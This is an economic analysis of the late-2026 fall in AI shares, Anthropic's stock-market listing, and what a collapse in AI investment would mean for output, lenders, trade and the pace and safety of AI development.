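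## The fall in AI shares in October and November 2026

AI shares fell steeply in October and November 2026 and had regained only part of the loss by early December. This is not yet a collapse, because the largest companies are still raising money and building. In 2000, however, technology shares fell well before telecoms companies cut their investment.

### From the October highs to early December

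AI shares had already fallen and recovered several times that year. Investing News Network describes a correction in the Nasdaq Composite by the end of March, a return to record highs by May, and a drop in June after the chip maker Broadcom repeated its long-term forecast for AI revenue instead of raising it. The autumn fall began from new highs. According to Head Topics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery*, Nvidia's shares set a record on 6 October, when the company was worth about $5.7 trillion. In mid-October, AI shares fell around the world as alarm over CoreWeave's bonds spread.

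A much sharper fall came on 5 November, two days after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4% in its worst day since April 2025. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia fell 9.3% and its rival AMD 17.3%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost 2% to 4%.

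Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after several days of press reports about his conduct. By then Nvidia was on course to lose more than $700 billion in value in less than a week, according to CBS News' *Nvidia on track to lose more than $700 billion in value*. The company announced excellent results on 17 November, but its board also said it did not intend to bring Huang back, and the shares kept falling. On 20 November the S&P 500 lost another 3.7% and closed in a correction.

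Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after President Trump urged it to, Peck (2026) reports in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Nvidia's shares rose 31% that day. Independent directors are still investigating, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

The relief ended on 25 November, when figures showed inflation at 3.8%, above the 2% target of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Nasdaq-100 fell to its lowest point of the autumn that day but recovered most of the loss before the close. The week was still the S&P 500's best since April 2025.

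Share prices rose again on 1 December and then steadied. On 3 December the S&P 500 closed at 7,405.98 and the Nasdaq Composite at 24,773.02, according to CNA's *Wall Street ends mixed after US senators grill Nvidia CEO* (2026). The S&P 500 was then about 5% below its October record and the Nasdaq about 10% below. The same day, senators questioned Huang about the diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. Nvidia's shares were 37% below their peak, NDTV Profit's *Wall Street Highlights* reports, so they had lost part of what they gained when Huang returned.

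### Anthropic's first days on the market

Anthropic went public during this decline. Demand was strong enough for it to price its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and to sell more of them than planned. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The banks' option to buy additional shares later raised the total to $93.5 billion.

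Trading in Anthropic's shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, and they ended the day at $97.17. *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they closed below the offer price for the first time on 24 November, at $81.91, after falling to $75.61. By 1 December they had recovered to $110.76.

Some reports made the fall look worse than it was. Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut* describes a fall in the company's value from nearly $2 trillion to around $1 trillion, although the shares had fallen by about a third. The higher figure includes shares that staff and others have a right to receive in future, while the lower one counts only existing shares. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion by the first method and $1.1 trillion by the second.

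A fall below the offer price is a poor guide to a company's future. Facebook's shares fell below theirs on their second day of trading in 2012, and SpaceX's did so after about a month in the summer of 2026. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, the fund manager Peter Andersen suggests that Anthropic's offer price was too high, as it is at most listings. At $1.5 trillion, investors were paying about 40 times the company's sales over the previous year.

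The sale matters more as evidence about funding. Investors asked for more than $500 billion of shares, and Anthropic already had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. That was enough to cover the $69.8 billion due on its computing commitments over the following twelve months without borrowing.

### Why reports give different losses

In late November, news outlets described "the Nasdaq" in headlines as being in a correction or a bear market, sometimes on the same day. The name can refer to either of two indices. The Nasdaq Composite includes nearly all the companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, while the Nasdaq-100 includes only the largest non-financial ones, so the big AI companies affect it more. On 5 November the Composite fell 5.5% and the Nasdaq-100 fell 6.4%.

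The size of the fall also depends on whether it is measured at the day's low or at the close. According to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026), the Nasdaq-100 peaked near 31,361 in early October. On 25 November it fell as low as 24,910, or 20.6% below the peak, which is a bear market. It closed at about 26,047, or 16.9% below the peak, which is a correction. Both descriptions are accurate, but comparisons with past crashes usually use closing prices.

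### Who lost most

An index of the whole market conceals how unevenly the losses fell. In November, shares in neoclouds stood about 72% below their highs on average and those of chip makers about 50%, while Microsoft and Amazon were down only about 13%. The brokerage JM Financial measured falls from the year's peaks in a note dated 27 November, which NDTV Profit summarises:

| Index or company | Fall from 2026 peak |
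|---|---|
| SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor | about 65% |
| Kospi (South Korea) | 48.5% |
| US chip index | 40.1% |
| Taiex (Taiwan) | 23.3% |
| Nikkei (Japan) | 21.7% |
| S&P 500 (United States) | 8.1% |

The average fall of 50% for chip makers is compatible with a 40% fall in the chip index. Companies reach their highs on different days, so the average of their falls is usually larger than the fall in the index.

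Debt explains much of why neocloud shares fell further than those of the large cloud companies. Suppose a neocloud owns data centres worth $10 billion and owes $7 billion, which leaves $3 billion for its shareholders. If investors decide that the data centres are worth 20% less, the shareholders are left with $1 billion, a loss of two-thirds. Shareholders in a company with the same data centres and no debt would lose 20%. Amazon's retail profits also support its share price.

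Shares in ordinary American companies fell much less, which suggests that investors doubted the AI build-out in particular. The companies whose shares fell most were often those that most needed new money. Amazon can still build data centres with its shares down 13%, but a neocloud whose shares have fallen 72% must sell more than three times as many shares as before to raise the same sum.

### What caused the fall

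**Interest rates.** When safe bonds pay more, investors pay less for profits far in the future. $100 due in ten years is worth $67.60 now at an interest rate of 4%, and $61.40, or 9% less, at 5%. The yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5.08% on 2 December, and traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise its own rate at its meeting on 8–9 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

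Higher interest rates probably made AI shares more fragile, but they don't explain the timing or size of the fall well. On 5 November, the ten-year yield fell from 4.90% to 4.84% as investors sold shares. In early December, shares kept the gains from their recovery while the yield rose. A rise of one percentage point in rates would also cut the present value of profits twenty years away by only about 17%, much less than the chip index's 40% fall. Higher rates do more harm to companies that must borrow, because they raise those companies' costs as well as lowering the value of their future profits.

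**Political resistance to building.** JM Financial counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in the midterm elections, and voters favoured restrictions in 40 of them. Places that already have a dispute are more likely to hold a vote, so the results don't show that almost all Americans oppose data centres. But developers want to build in many of the places that voted, and the Democrats' gains also made state and federal limits more likely.

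Delays cost developers money even if a project eventually goes ahead. A developer that has borrowed $5 billion at 9% owes $450 million in interest for each year the building is unfinished. Utkarsh Ahuja of the investment firm Moon Pursuit Capital told Investing News Network that longer approvals and more expensive financing can reduce returns even when demand is as strong as expected.

The votes would explain the losses of 5 November fairly well. Shares in GE Vernova, which sells power equipment to data centres, fell 7.5%, and shares in chip makers, whose sales depend on new data centres, fell much further than those of companies that already own many. The main difficulty with this explanation is that investors knew the election results on 4 November, when the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies rose 3%. They may have needed a day to notice the local votes, or they may have already been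 nervous about something else when the news came.

**Doubts about financing** appeared first, with CoreWeave's bonds in mid-October, and help explain why neoclouds and chip makers lost so much more than Microsoft. JM Financial notes that Nvidia's stakes in private companies have grown to $47.9 billion, so some investors wondered how much of the demand for its chips depended on its own money. JM Financial calls OpenAI's disappointing November funding round the first sign that outside investors might stop funding weaker customers. Banks also paused a large loan for a data centre in Malaysia, although that followed new American rules on exporting chips there.

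Nvidia's shares were at about $174 the day before Huang resigned, about $125 on 20 November, and about $164 after his return. They regained about four-fifths of the loss in a single day, which is good evidence that his departure caused most of it. One reason investors cared so much, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Rockets 33% After Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, is that Nvidia depends on other companies to manufacture its chips, and analysts thought Huang's relationships helped it secure scarce capacity on good terms. CoreWeave and Nebius rose by as much as 30% on the same news, since neoclouds rely on Nvidia's support.

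Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the Swiss bank Swissquote, had argued that customers buy Nvidia's computing power and software, which would not disappear with its chief executive. She was probably right about sales over the next year. The leadership crisis can't explain the whole decline in AI shares, or even the whole decline in Nvidia's. The company had lost more than a fifth of its value before the press reports appeared, and the Nasdaq-100 reached its low two days after Huang returned.

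Doubts about financing explain the widest range of facts, including the order of events and the pattern of losses. The elections and Huang's resignation then caused specific sharp drops in a market that higher interest rates had already made more vulnerable. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) attributes the fall to a similar mixture of circular financing, the crisis at Nvidia and the Democrats' gains. The causes reinforced one another, so nobody can say exactly how much each one lowered an index. For example, lenders worry more about a delayed data centre when its owner has borrowed heavily.

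### When fear of AI moved the market

The main explanations for the fall in October and November do not involve the danger of AI, but concern about that danger had moved the market in September. Investors sold AI and chip shares around the world after Dario Amodei called on 12 September for slower development and other industry leaders agreed. Steve Sosnick of the brokerage Interactive Brokers told Reuters that a rethink of AI spending would affect the whole economy.

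Investors could have sold shares on that news because they thought laboratories might train fewer models and buy fewer chips, even if they didn't believe AI might kill anyone. Many moved their money into software and the largest technology companies, which fits an expectation of lower chip sales better than a fear of catastrophe. Chip shares recovered within about a week, helped by the success of Meta's new Muse assistant, and no agreement to slow down had followed. The episode shows that safety concerns can affect share prices, but a real limit on training would test those prices much more severely.

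Safety concerns can also affect fundraising. OpenAI has ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, and Sam Altman said that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". OpenAI loses billions of dollars a quarter, so waiting deprives it of an important source of money, though its finances may also have influenced the decision.

A smaller example came in December, when Anthropic said its models had found a theoretical way to break mathematical problems used in encryption, which keeps online communications private. Nobody can yet use the method in a practical attack. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell 8.3% on 3 December after Anthropic, Apple and other companies backed the US government's call to overhaul encryption because of threats from AI.

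### Whether this is the collapse or a repricing

JM Financial calls the fall a repricing, meaning investors now pay less for the same expected profits. Profits have kept growing. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October, 103% more than a year earlier. It expects about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Analysts raised their 2027 forecasts for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many AI chips, by 7% in a month.

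The forward price-earnings ratio, the usual way to separate prices from profits, divides a share's price by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next year. If a share costs $100 and analysts expect a profit of $4, the ratio is 25. If the price then drops to $63 while the forecast rises to $4.80, the ratio falls to about 13. JM Financial puts Nvidia's ratio at around 13, its lowest in five years. The Nasdaq's fell to about 19.6, and the S&P 500's was about 17 on 1 December, its lowest since 2023.

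Some investors took the fall as a chance to buy. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, raised its rating of American shares for 2027. Scott Chronert of Citigroup expects chip makers' profit growth to slow gradually, but thinks their share prices already allow for a worse slowdown.

Low ratios would not protect investors if the forecasts were wrong. If the profit on the $63 share was $2.40 instead of $4.80, its buyers would have paid 26 times earnings for a shrinking company. Chip makers are particularly exposed to this risk because their sales can peak just before their customers cut back, as Cisco's did. Customers placed most of the orders behind Nvidia's latest results before investors began to worry.

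Neither of the two conditions for a collapse, a sharp fall in AI investment and a wave of defaults, has been met. The four largest American cloud companies spent a record amount in the third quarter, and CoreWeave, the borrower that worries lenders most, has kept up its payments. Those who think the collapse has begun can point to share price falls of more than 70% among neoclouds and to OpenAI's difficult funding round.

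Money was also still available at the start of December. Amazon set out to raise $13 billion from notes that investors can exchange for shares. Banks had begun selling a new loan to CoreWeave, secured on its contract with Meta, and the data-centre company Hut 8 announced a $7.2 billion lease to a developer of frontier models. But lenders seemed to be becoming more selective. CoreWeave could borrow against the Meta contract, but the price of insuring CoreWeave's own debt had reached a new high in late November.

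The fall so far has been a repricing, but a repricing can lead to a collapse. If neoclouds and OpenAI ran short of money and cut their orders, the profit forecasts that now make chip shares look cheap would fall too. Lu Zhang of the investment firm Fusion Fund argued in September that the largest technology companies have to keep investing because they can't let a competitor control the supply of computing power. If she is right, their spending could make up for much of what weaker companies cancel.

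The next clear test of whether the fall has spread from share prices to investment comes in late January 2027, when the four cloud companies report their results and are expected to give their first forecasts of capital spending for that year. JM Financial expects a total of $935 billion. Plans close to that would suggest that the fall had not spread, at least among the companies that can pay for most of their own building. If the four companies planned to spend about $730 billion, the same as in 2026, there would be no collapse, but suppliers would sell far less than they had prepared for. A lower total would mean that the fall had reached investment.

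## What a collapse would do to the economy and to AI development

A collapse in AI investment would hurt many people who own no AI shares. In official scenarios, it reduces annual output in the United States or Britain by roughly 2%. That would be a serious downturn, but probably not part of a global recession. The effect on the danger from AI is harder to judge, because a collapse would slow the training of new models but leave existing ones in use.

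### What the official scenarios assume

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published a scenario on 13 October 2026 in which AI's productivity gains or profits disappoint investors, AI investment falls sharply and asset prices drop steeply. In this scenario, world output is 1.1% lower by 2028 than it would otherwise have been, and US output is 1.8% lower, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026).

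US output could still end up above today's level. Republic World's *IMF Raises Its Forecast for World Growth This Year* (2026) reports that the IMF expects the US economy to grow by 2.3% in 2027. Two years at that pace would raise output by about 4.7%. The loss in the scenario would cut that to about 2.8%, or 1.4% a year. If the whole loss came in one year, growth that year would be about 0.5%, and output could shrink for part of the year. Petya Koeva Brooks, the IMF's deputy research director, told Reuters that even this scenario was unlikely to slow world growth to the level of a global recession.

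The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) describes a scenario in which US share prices fall by 45% over six quarters, the gap between company and government borrowing costs widens by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar keeps losing value. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points, with more expensive credit accounting for about half of that loss and lower share prices for about 36%. The Bank probably assumed a harsher shock than the IMF did, because Britain loses more in the Bank's scenario than the United States does in the IMF's, even though most of the largest AI companies are American.

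Both scenarios describe what might follow a crash, but not how likely one is. In its annual report, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) compares the AI boom with the canal building of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s and the dot-com boom, all of which ended in recessions, according to Lider's Croatian summary, *BIS upozorava* (2026). A list of famous crashes leaves out booms that ended without a crash, so it can't show how often a recession follows a boom.

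### Less building and equipment

The first loss to the economy would come from companies cutting investment. *AI and the global economy*, a BIS bulletin (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), puts spending on data centres, the computers inside them and factories for IT equipment at 0.8% of US output. Halving that spending would directly remove 0.4% of output. Part of that loss would fall on other countries, because the US imports much of the equipment.

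The four largest cloud companies plan to invest $730 billion in 2026, equivalent to more than 2% of US output, but that total includes spending on sites abroad and on some of Amazon's warehouses.

Investment can also slow the economy without falling. If companies raise their spending from $100 billion to $150 billion, they add $50 billion to that year's demand. If they spend $150 billion again the next year, they keep everyone employed but add nothing to growth. The BIS describes a worse outcome, in which disappointing returns cause lenders to pull back suddenly and lead to a "protracted investment bust", as American Banker's *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns* reports.

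Lider reports that builders and engineering firms are especially vulnerable because they have weaker finances than the technology companies they work for. Firms that build power stations could lose orders too, since AI has revived investment in electricity generation. Their workers would then spend less in shops and restaurants that have no connection with AI.

### Lower household wealth

People who lose money on shares tend to spend less, even if they keep their jobs. Suppose households cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. A $5.2 trillion fall in share values would then reduce spending by:

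0.03 × $5.2 trillion = $156 billion a year

That is roughly half a percent of US output. The result depends heavily on the 3 cents. At 2 cents the reduction is $104 billion, and at 5 cents it is $260 billion.

The calculation also assumes that American households bear the whole loss, although foreigners own some of the shares. Rich households own most of the rest, and they can often absorb a loss without cutting their spending. A fall that reverses within weeks, as part of November's did, probably changes spending very little.

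There are also reasons to expect a larger effect. The value of shares relative to household income has more than doubled since 2010, according to Business Standard's *BIS flags AI spending boom as growing threat to global financial stability* (2026), so the same percentage fall now costs households about twice as much relative to their income. A 45% fall, as in the Bank of England's scenario, would also wipe out several times more than $5.2 trillion. If American households lost $20 trillion, for example, and cut their spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $600 billion a year, nearly 2% of US output. That alone would be about as large as the total American loss in the IMF's scenario.

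Borrowing by investors could make the fall in share prices steeper. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own money, borrows another $100 and buys $200 of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund holds $180 and still owes $100, so it has only $80 of its own money left. To keep its debt no larger than its own money, it must sell $20 of shares to repay part of the loan, which pushes prices down further. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has warned of forced sales like this by hedge funds. The Bank of England says that hedge funds' borrowing from their brokers rose by about 40% in a year and that their share holdings have become more concentrated in industries such as chip making.

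### Losses at lenders and investment funds

Lenders to AI companies would lose money next, and might then lend less to everyone else. The Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability found that debt, guarantees and future leases linked to AI computing could exceed $3 trillion (Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*). Mint reports that seven large technology companies have more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments, nearly $1 trillion of leases that have not begun, and less than $1 trillion of ordinary debt.

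Those sums are far larger than the likely losses. A company that has promised to rent a building for 15 years may still use it after a crash, or find another tenant. The Federal Reserve says large companies' guarantees could help the financial system by shifting losses to them from lenders. But the guarantees leave those companies owing much more in a downturn than their balance sheets suggest.

The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, utilities and related borrowers. If borrowers defaulted on a tenth of that and the banks recovered 60 cents on the dollar, the banks would lose about $40 billion. They could probably survive such a loss, especially if it were spread over several years. The Bank of England found that British banks had already withstood stress tests harsher than its AI scenario.

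Private credit funds may be less steady. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the funds' loans to AI-related companies grew from almost nothing in 2016 to $200 billion in 2025, or 8% of all their lending. Fortune (2026) reports that direct lending funds, a type of private credit fund, have about 15% of their portfolios in AI and information technology combined. Some funds that take money from ordinary savers have already had to sell assets to meet withdrawals. A fund in that position has little to lend, even to healthy businesses such as a chain of dentists or a parts manufacturer.

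The European Central Bank has compared American private credit, worth about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, with the $1.5 trillion of risky mortgages widely blamed for the 2008 banking crash. But it noted that private credit funds borrow less and that the mortgages were a much larger share of the economy, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. AI loans are also only a small part of private credit. Losses would therefore have to spread well beyond AI to cause a repeat of 2008.

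Some of the losses might take years to appear. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports a warning from the credit rating agency Moody's that weaker borrowers may struggle to replace loans due between 2027 and 2029. Borrowers outside AI would face higher interest rates sooner. With the 3.5-point rise in the Bank of England's scenario, a company that replaced £100 million of debt would pay an extra £3.5 million a year in interest.

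The autumn fall in AI shares was a mild test of these links. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that losses had spread little between markets and that the UK financial system had coped well. But the Bank thinks the complex and circular financing of AI is making losses increasingly likely to spread this way.

### Losses abroad

Countries that sell AI equipment would lose exports. The IMF's chief economist, Silvana Tenreyro, said that trade in AI goods grew by 29% between 2023 and 2025, while world trade grew by 8.3%. Without AI goods, trade would have grown by 4.6%. South Korea depends on a few companies. Five firms earned 43% of its export income in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier, according to Aldasoro and colleagues.

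Prices of chips and related goods would probably fall, along with the quantities sold. South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore have charged more for these goods, which raised their national incomes faster than their production. A collapse would reverse some of that gain. Countries that import the equipment could buy it more cheaply, though that would be little help to a country whose own data centres had lost their funding.

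Losses would also reach countries that make little AI equipment, because their pension funds and other investors own foreign AI shares and bonds. Britain's share index, for example, contains few AI companies, but a global crash would still make it more expensive for British firms to raise money.

### Which assumptions matter most

The cost of credit matters more than share prices in the Bank of England's scenario. A fall in share prices that barely affected lending would do much less damage, and the Bank thinks it would be unlikely to threaten British financial stability on its own. But the Bank assumed that US and British government bond markets would keep working normally. If investors concluded that slower growth would make government debts harder to repay, they might demand higher interest from governments too, and the damage could be much worse.

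Central banks usually cut interest rates in a recession, which makes it cheaper for companies to refinance their debts. In 2026, however, the Federal Reserve raised rates for the first time since 2023, as Investing News Network reports, and US inflation was 3.8%. A collapse would reduce demand and ease some of the pressure on prices, but the Federal Reserve might still hesitate to cut rates if expensive oil kept inflation high.

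The damage from an AI crash could depend on when it happens. The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026) reports the IMF's view that AI investment has helped offset the economic drag from the war in the Middle East. In its main forecast, the IMF assumes that the Strait of Hormuz, an important oil route, will reopen by March 2027. If oil instead stayed above $130 a barrel through the first quarter, world growth in 2027 would be half a percentage point lower, before counting any loss from an AI crash.

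The long-term damage would depend on why investors lost money. In April, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warned that tougher competition could lower AI companies' profits and cause a crash "even if productivity gains are realized". Hospitals and law firms would then get useful AI at low prices while shareholders lost money, so the economy could recover fairly well. If AI turned out to be much less useful than expected, the economy would also lose the growth that companies and governments had been counting on.

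Ruchir Sharma, an investor and writer, expects the damage to be "severe but not permanent". In a Foreign Affairs article that The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026) summarises, he argues that AI will keep advancing after the speculation fades, as earlier technologies did. The official scenarios are consistent with his view, since a loss of about 2% is large but recoverable. That is less comforting for people who lose a job or retire during the slump.

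### Whether a recession would speed up automation

Greg Rosalsky, of NPR's Planet Money, argues that in a crash, companies would lay off staff because of falling sales and might then use AI instead of hiring again. But a downturn could also leave firms with less money to invest in AI and make them more dependent on human workers.

Aldasoro and colleagues report that nearly 80% of firms signalled plans to automate in recent calls with investors, though executives may exaggerate these plans to please shareholders. The effect on employment has been modest so far. Between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, employment in the American industries most exposed to AI grew by about 0.8 percentage points less than in the least exposed ones. Few workers have yet lost their jobs to AI, and many firms are still waiting to see how reliable it is.

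A recession would tend to speed up the replacement of workers with AI where it requires little upfront spending, and delay it where it requires a lot. Suppose an insurer pays ten people $50,000 each to sort claims. If an existing AI service can do half the work for $50,000 a year, the insurer can cut five jobs and save $200,000 a year, and a recession gives it a stronger reason to do so. If it must first spend $1 million connecting the service to its old records, it needs five years to recover the cost and will probably postpone the project.

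A collapse could make AI cheaper or more expensive. Owners of idle data centres would cut prices to compete for customers, but OpenAI might have to raise its prices if investors stopped covering its losses.

Automation could also limit itself if enough people lost their incomes. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* models a "demand bottleneck", in which machines replace workers who were also customers. In the model, growth rises at first, but companies then have less reason to automate further because fewer people can afford their products. Growth eventually falls below its historical rate. The model covers several decades, so it is of limited use for predicting a recession, but the same problem could appear sooner if a crash and a wave of automation happened together.

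### How much AI progress would slow

A fall in investment would slow the growth of computing power before it reduced the total. Suppose a company has one million AI chips and plans to retire 200,000 and buy 500,000 over the next year. Its number of chips would grow by 30%. If it bought only 250,000, the number would still grow by 5%. The company could also keep training large models for a while by giving researchers some of the chips that now serve customers.

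How long a collapse would delay more capable AI depends on how much progress comes from extra computing power and how much from better methods. Suppose, for illustration, that each contributes half, and that time horizons now double every four months. Going from tasks that take a person 16 hours to tasks that take 160 hours, or a working month, requires 3.3 doublings, which would take about 13 months. If computing power stopped growing but methods kept improving at the same rate, each doubling would take eight months and the same progress nearly 27 months. If computing power kept growing at half its current rate, the same progress would take about 18 months.

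In this example, even a severe collapse delays AI from reaching a given level of ability by only about a year, and a milder one by four or five months. The delay could be longer, because researchers need computing power for the experiments that produce better methods. It could be shorter if AI systems took over more of the research and made better use of the remaining chips.

Some laboratories would slow down more than others. OpenAI would have to cut back early if its investors left, while Anthropic could draw on its cash and Google on its advertising profits. Total spending could therefore fall steeply while the best models kept improving, though more slowly.

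### Whether slower progress would mean less danger

A collapse would probably reduce the risk from future, much more capable systems in the short run, mainly by delaying them. If time horizons doubled every eight months instead of every four, they would grow eightfold rather than 64-fold during the two years it might take to pass a law. Inspectors and researchers would have more time to understand each generation of systems before the next arrived.

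Legislators might not use that time well. A recession would give them other priorities, and some might decide that fears about AI had been exaggerated. Their response could also depend on what caused the collapse. ETV Bharat's *AI Boom Could Trigger Sharp Equity Market Correction* (2026) reports that an IMF blog post lists disappointing profits, cyberattacks and incidents involving advanced AI among the possible triggers of a crash. A crash that began with a serious AI accident would increase support for strict rules, while one that began with poor sales could weaken it.

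A financial collapse would also be a poor substitute for the slowdown Dario Amodei has proposed, because a laboratory running out of money may lay off the people who study how its models behave. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra while investors were covering its losses, but a laboratory short of money would find it much harder to hold back a product it could sell. Businesses would still have reasons to avoid an AI supplier with a bad safety record, so laboratories would be more likely to protect safeguards that customers can see than long-term research on systems that don't exist yet.

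Fewer companies would probably remain at the frontier, because richer firms could buy failing laboratories or hire their staff. Two or three companies could agree on limits more easily than six, and regulators would have fewer places to inspect. But the survivors would have more political influence, and they might keep racing, because even two companies can face a prisoner's dilemma.

Lenders who seized chips from bankrupt neoclouds would want to rent or sell them quickly. If the hourly rent for a chip fell from $2 to 50 cents, using 1,000 chips for a day would cost $12,000 instead of $48,000. University safety researchers could then run experiments they can't afford now, but criminals and careless developers would pay less too. Training a frontier model would still take far more than 1,000 chips, as well as people who know how to use them, so cheaper computing power would spread existing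 abilities more than it would create new ones.

A government might also take over a failing laboratory to keep its models and staff out of foreign hands. State control could improve security and make it easier to order a halt. It could also place the most capable systems under military secrecy, preventing outside auditors and most legislators from examining them. If the government mainly wanted to beat China, a state project might take bigger risks than a company that answers to customers and courts.

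A collapse would not remove the models that already exist. Freely downloadable ones would stay on their users' computers even if their developers went bankrupt, and attackers could keep using them to find flaws in old software. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks and software suppliers would have less money to find and fix those flaws. The risk of cyberattacks could therefore rise during a collapse, even if no company trained another frontier model for a year.
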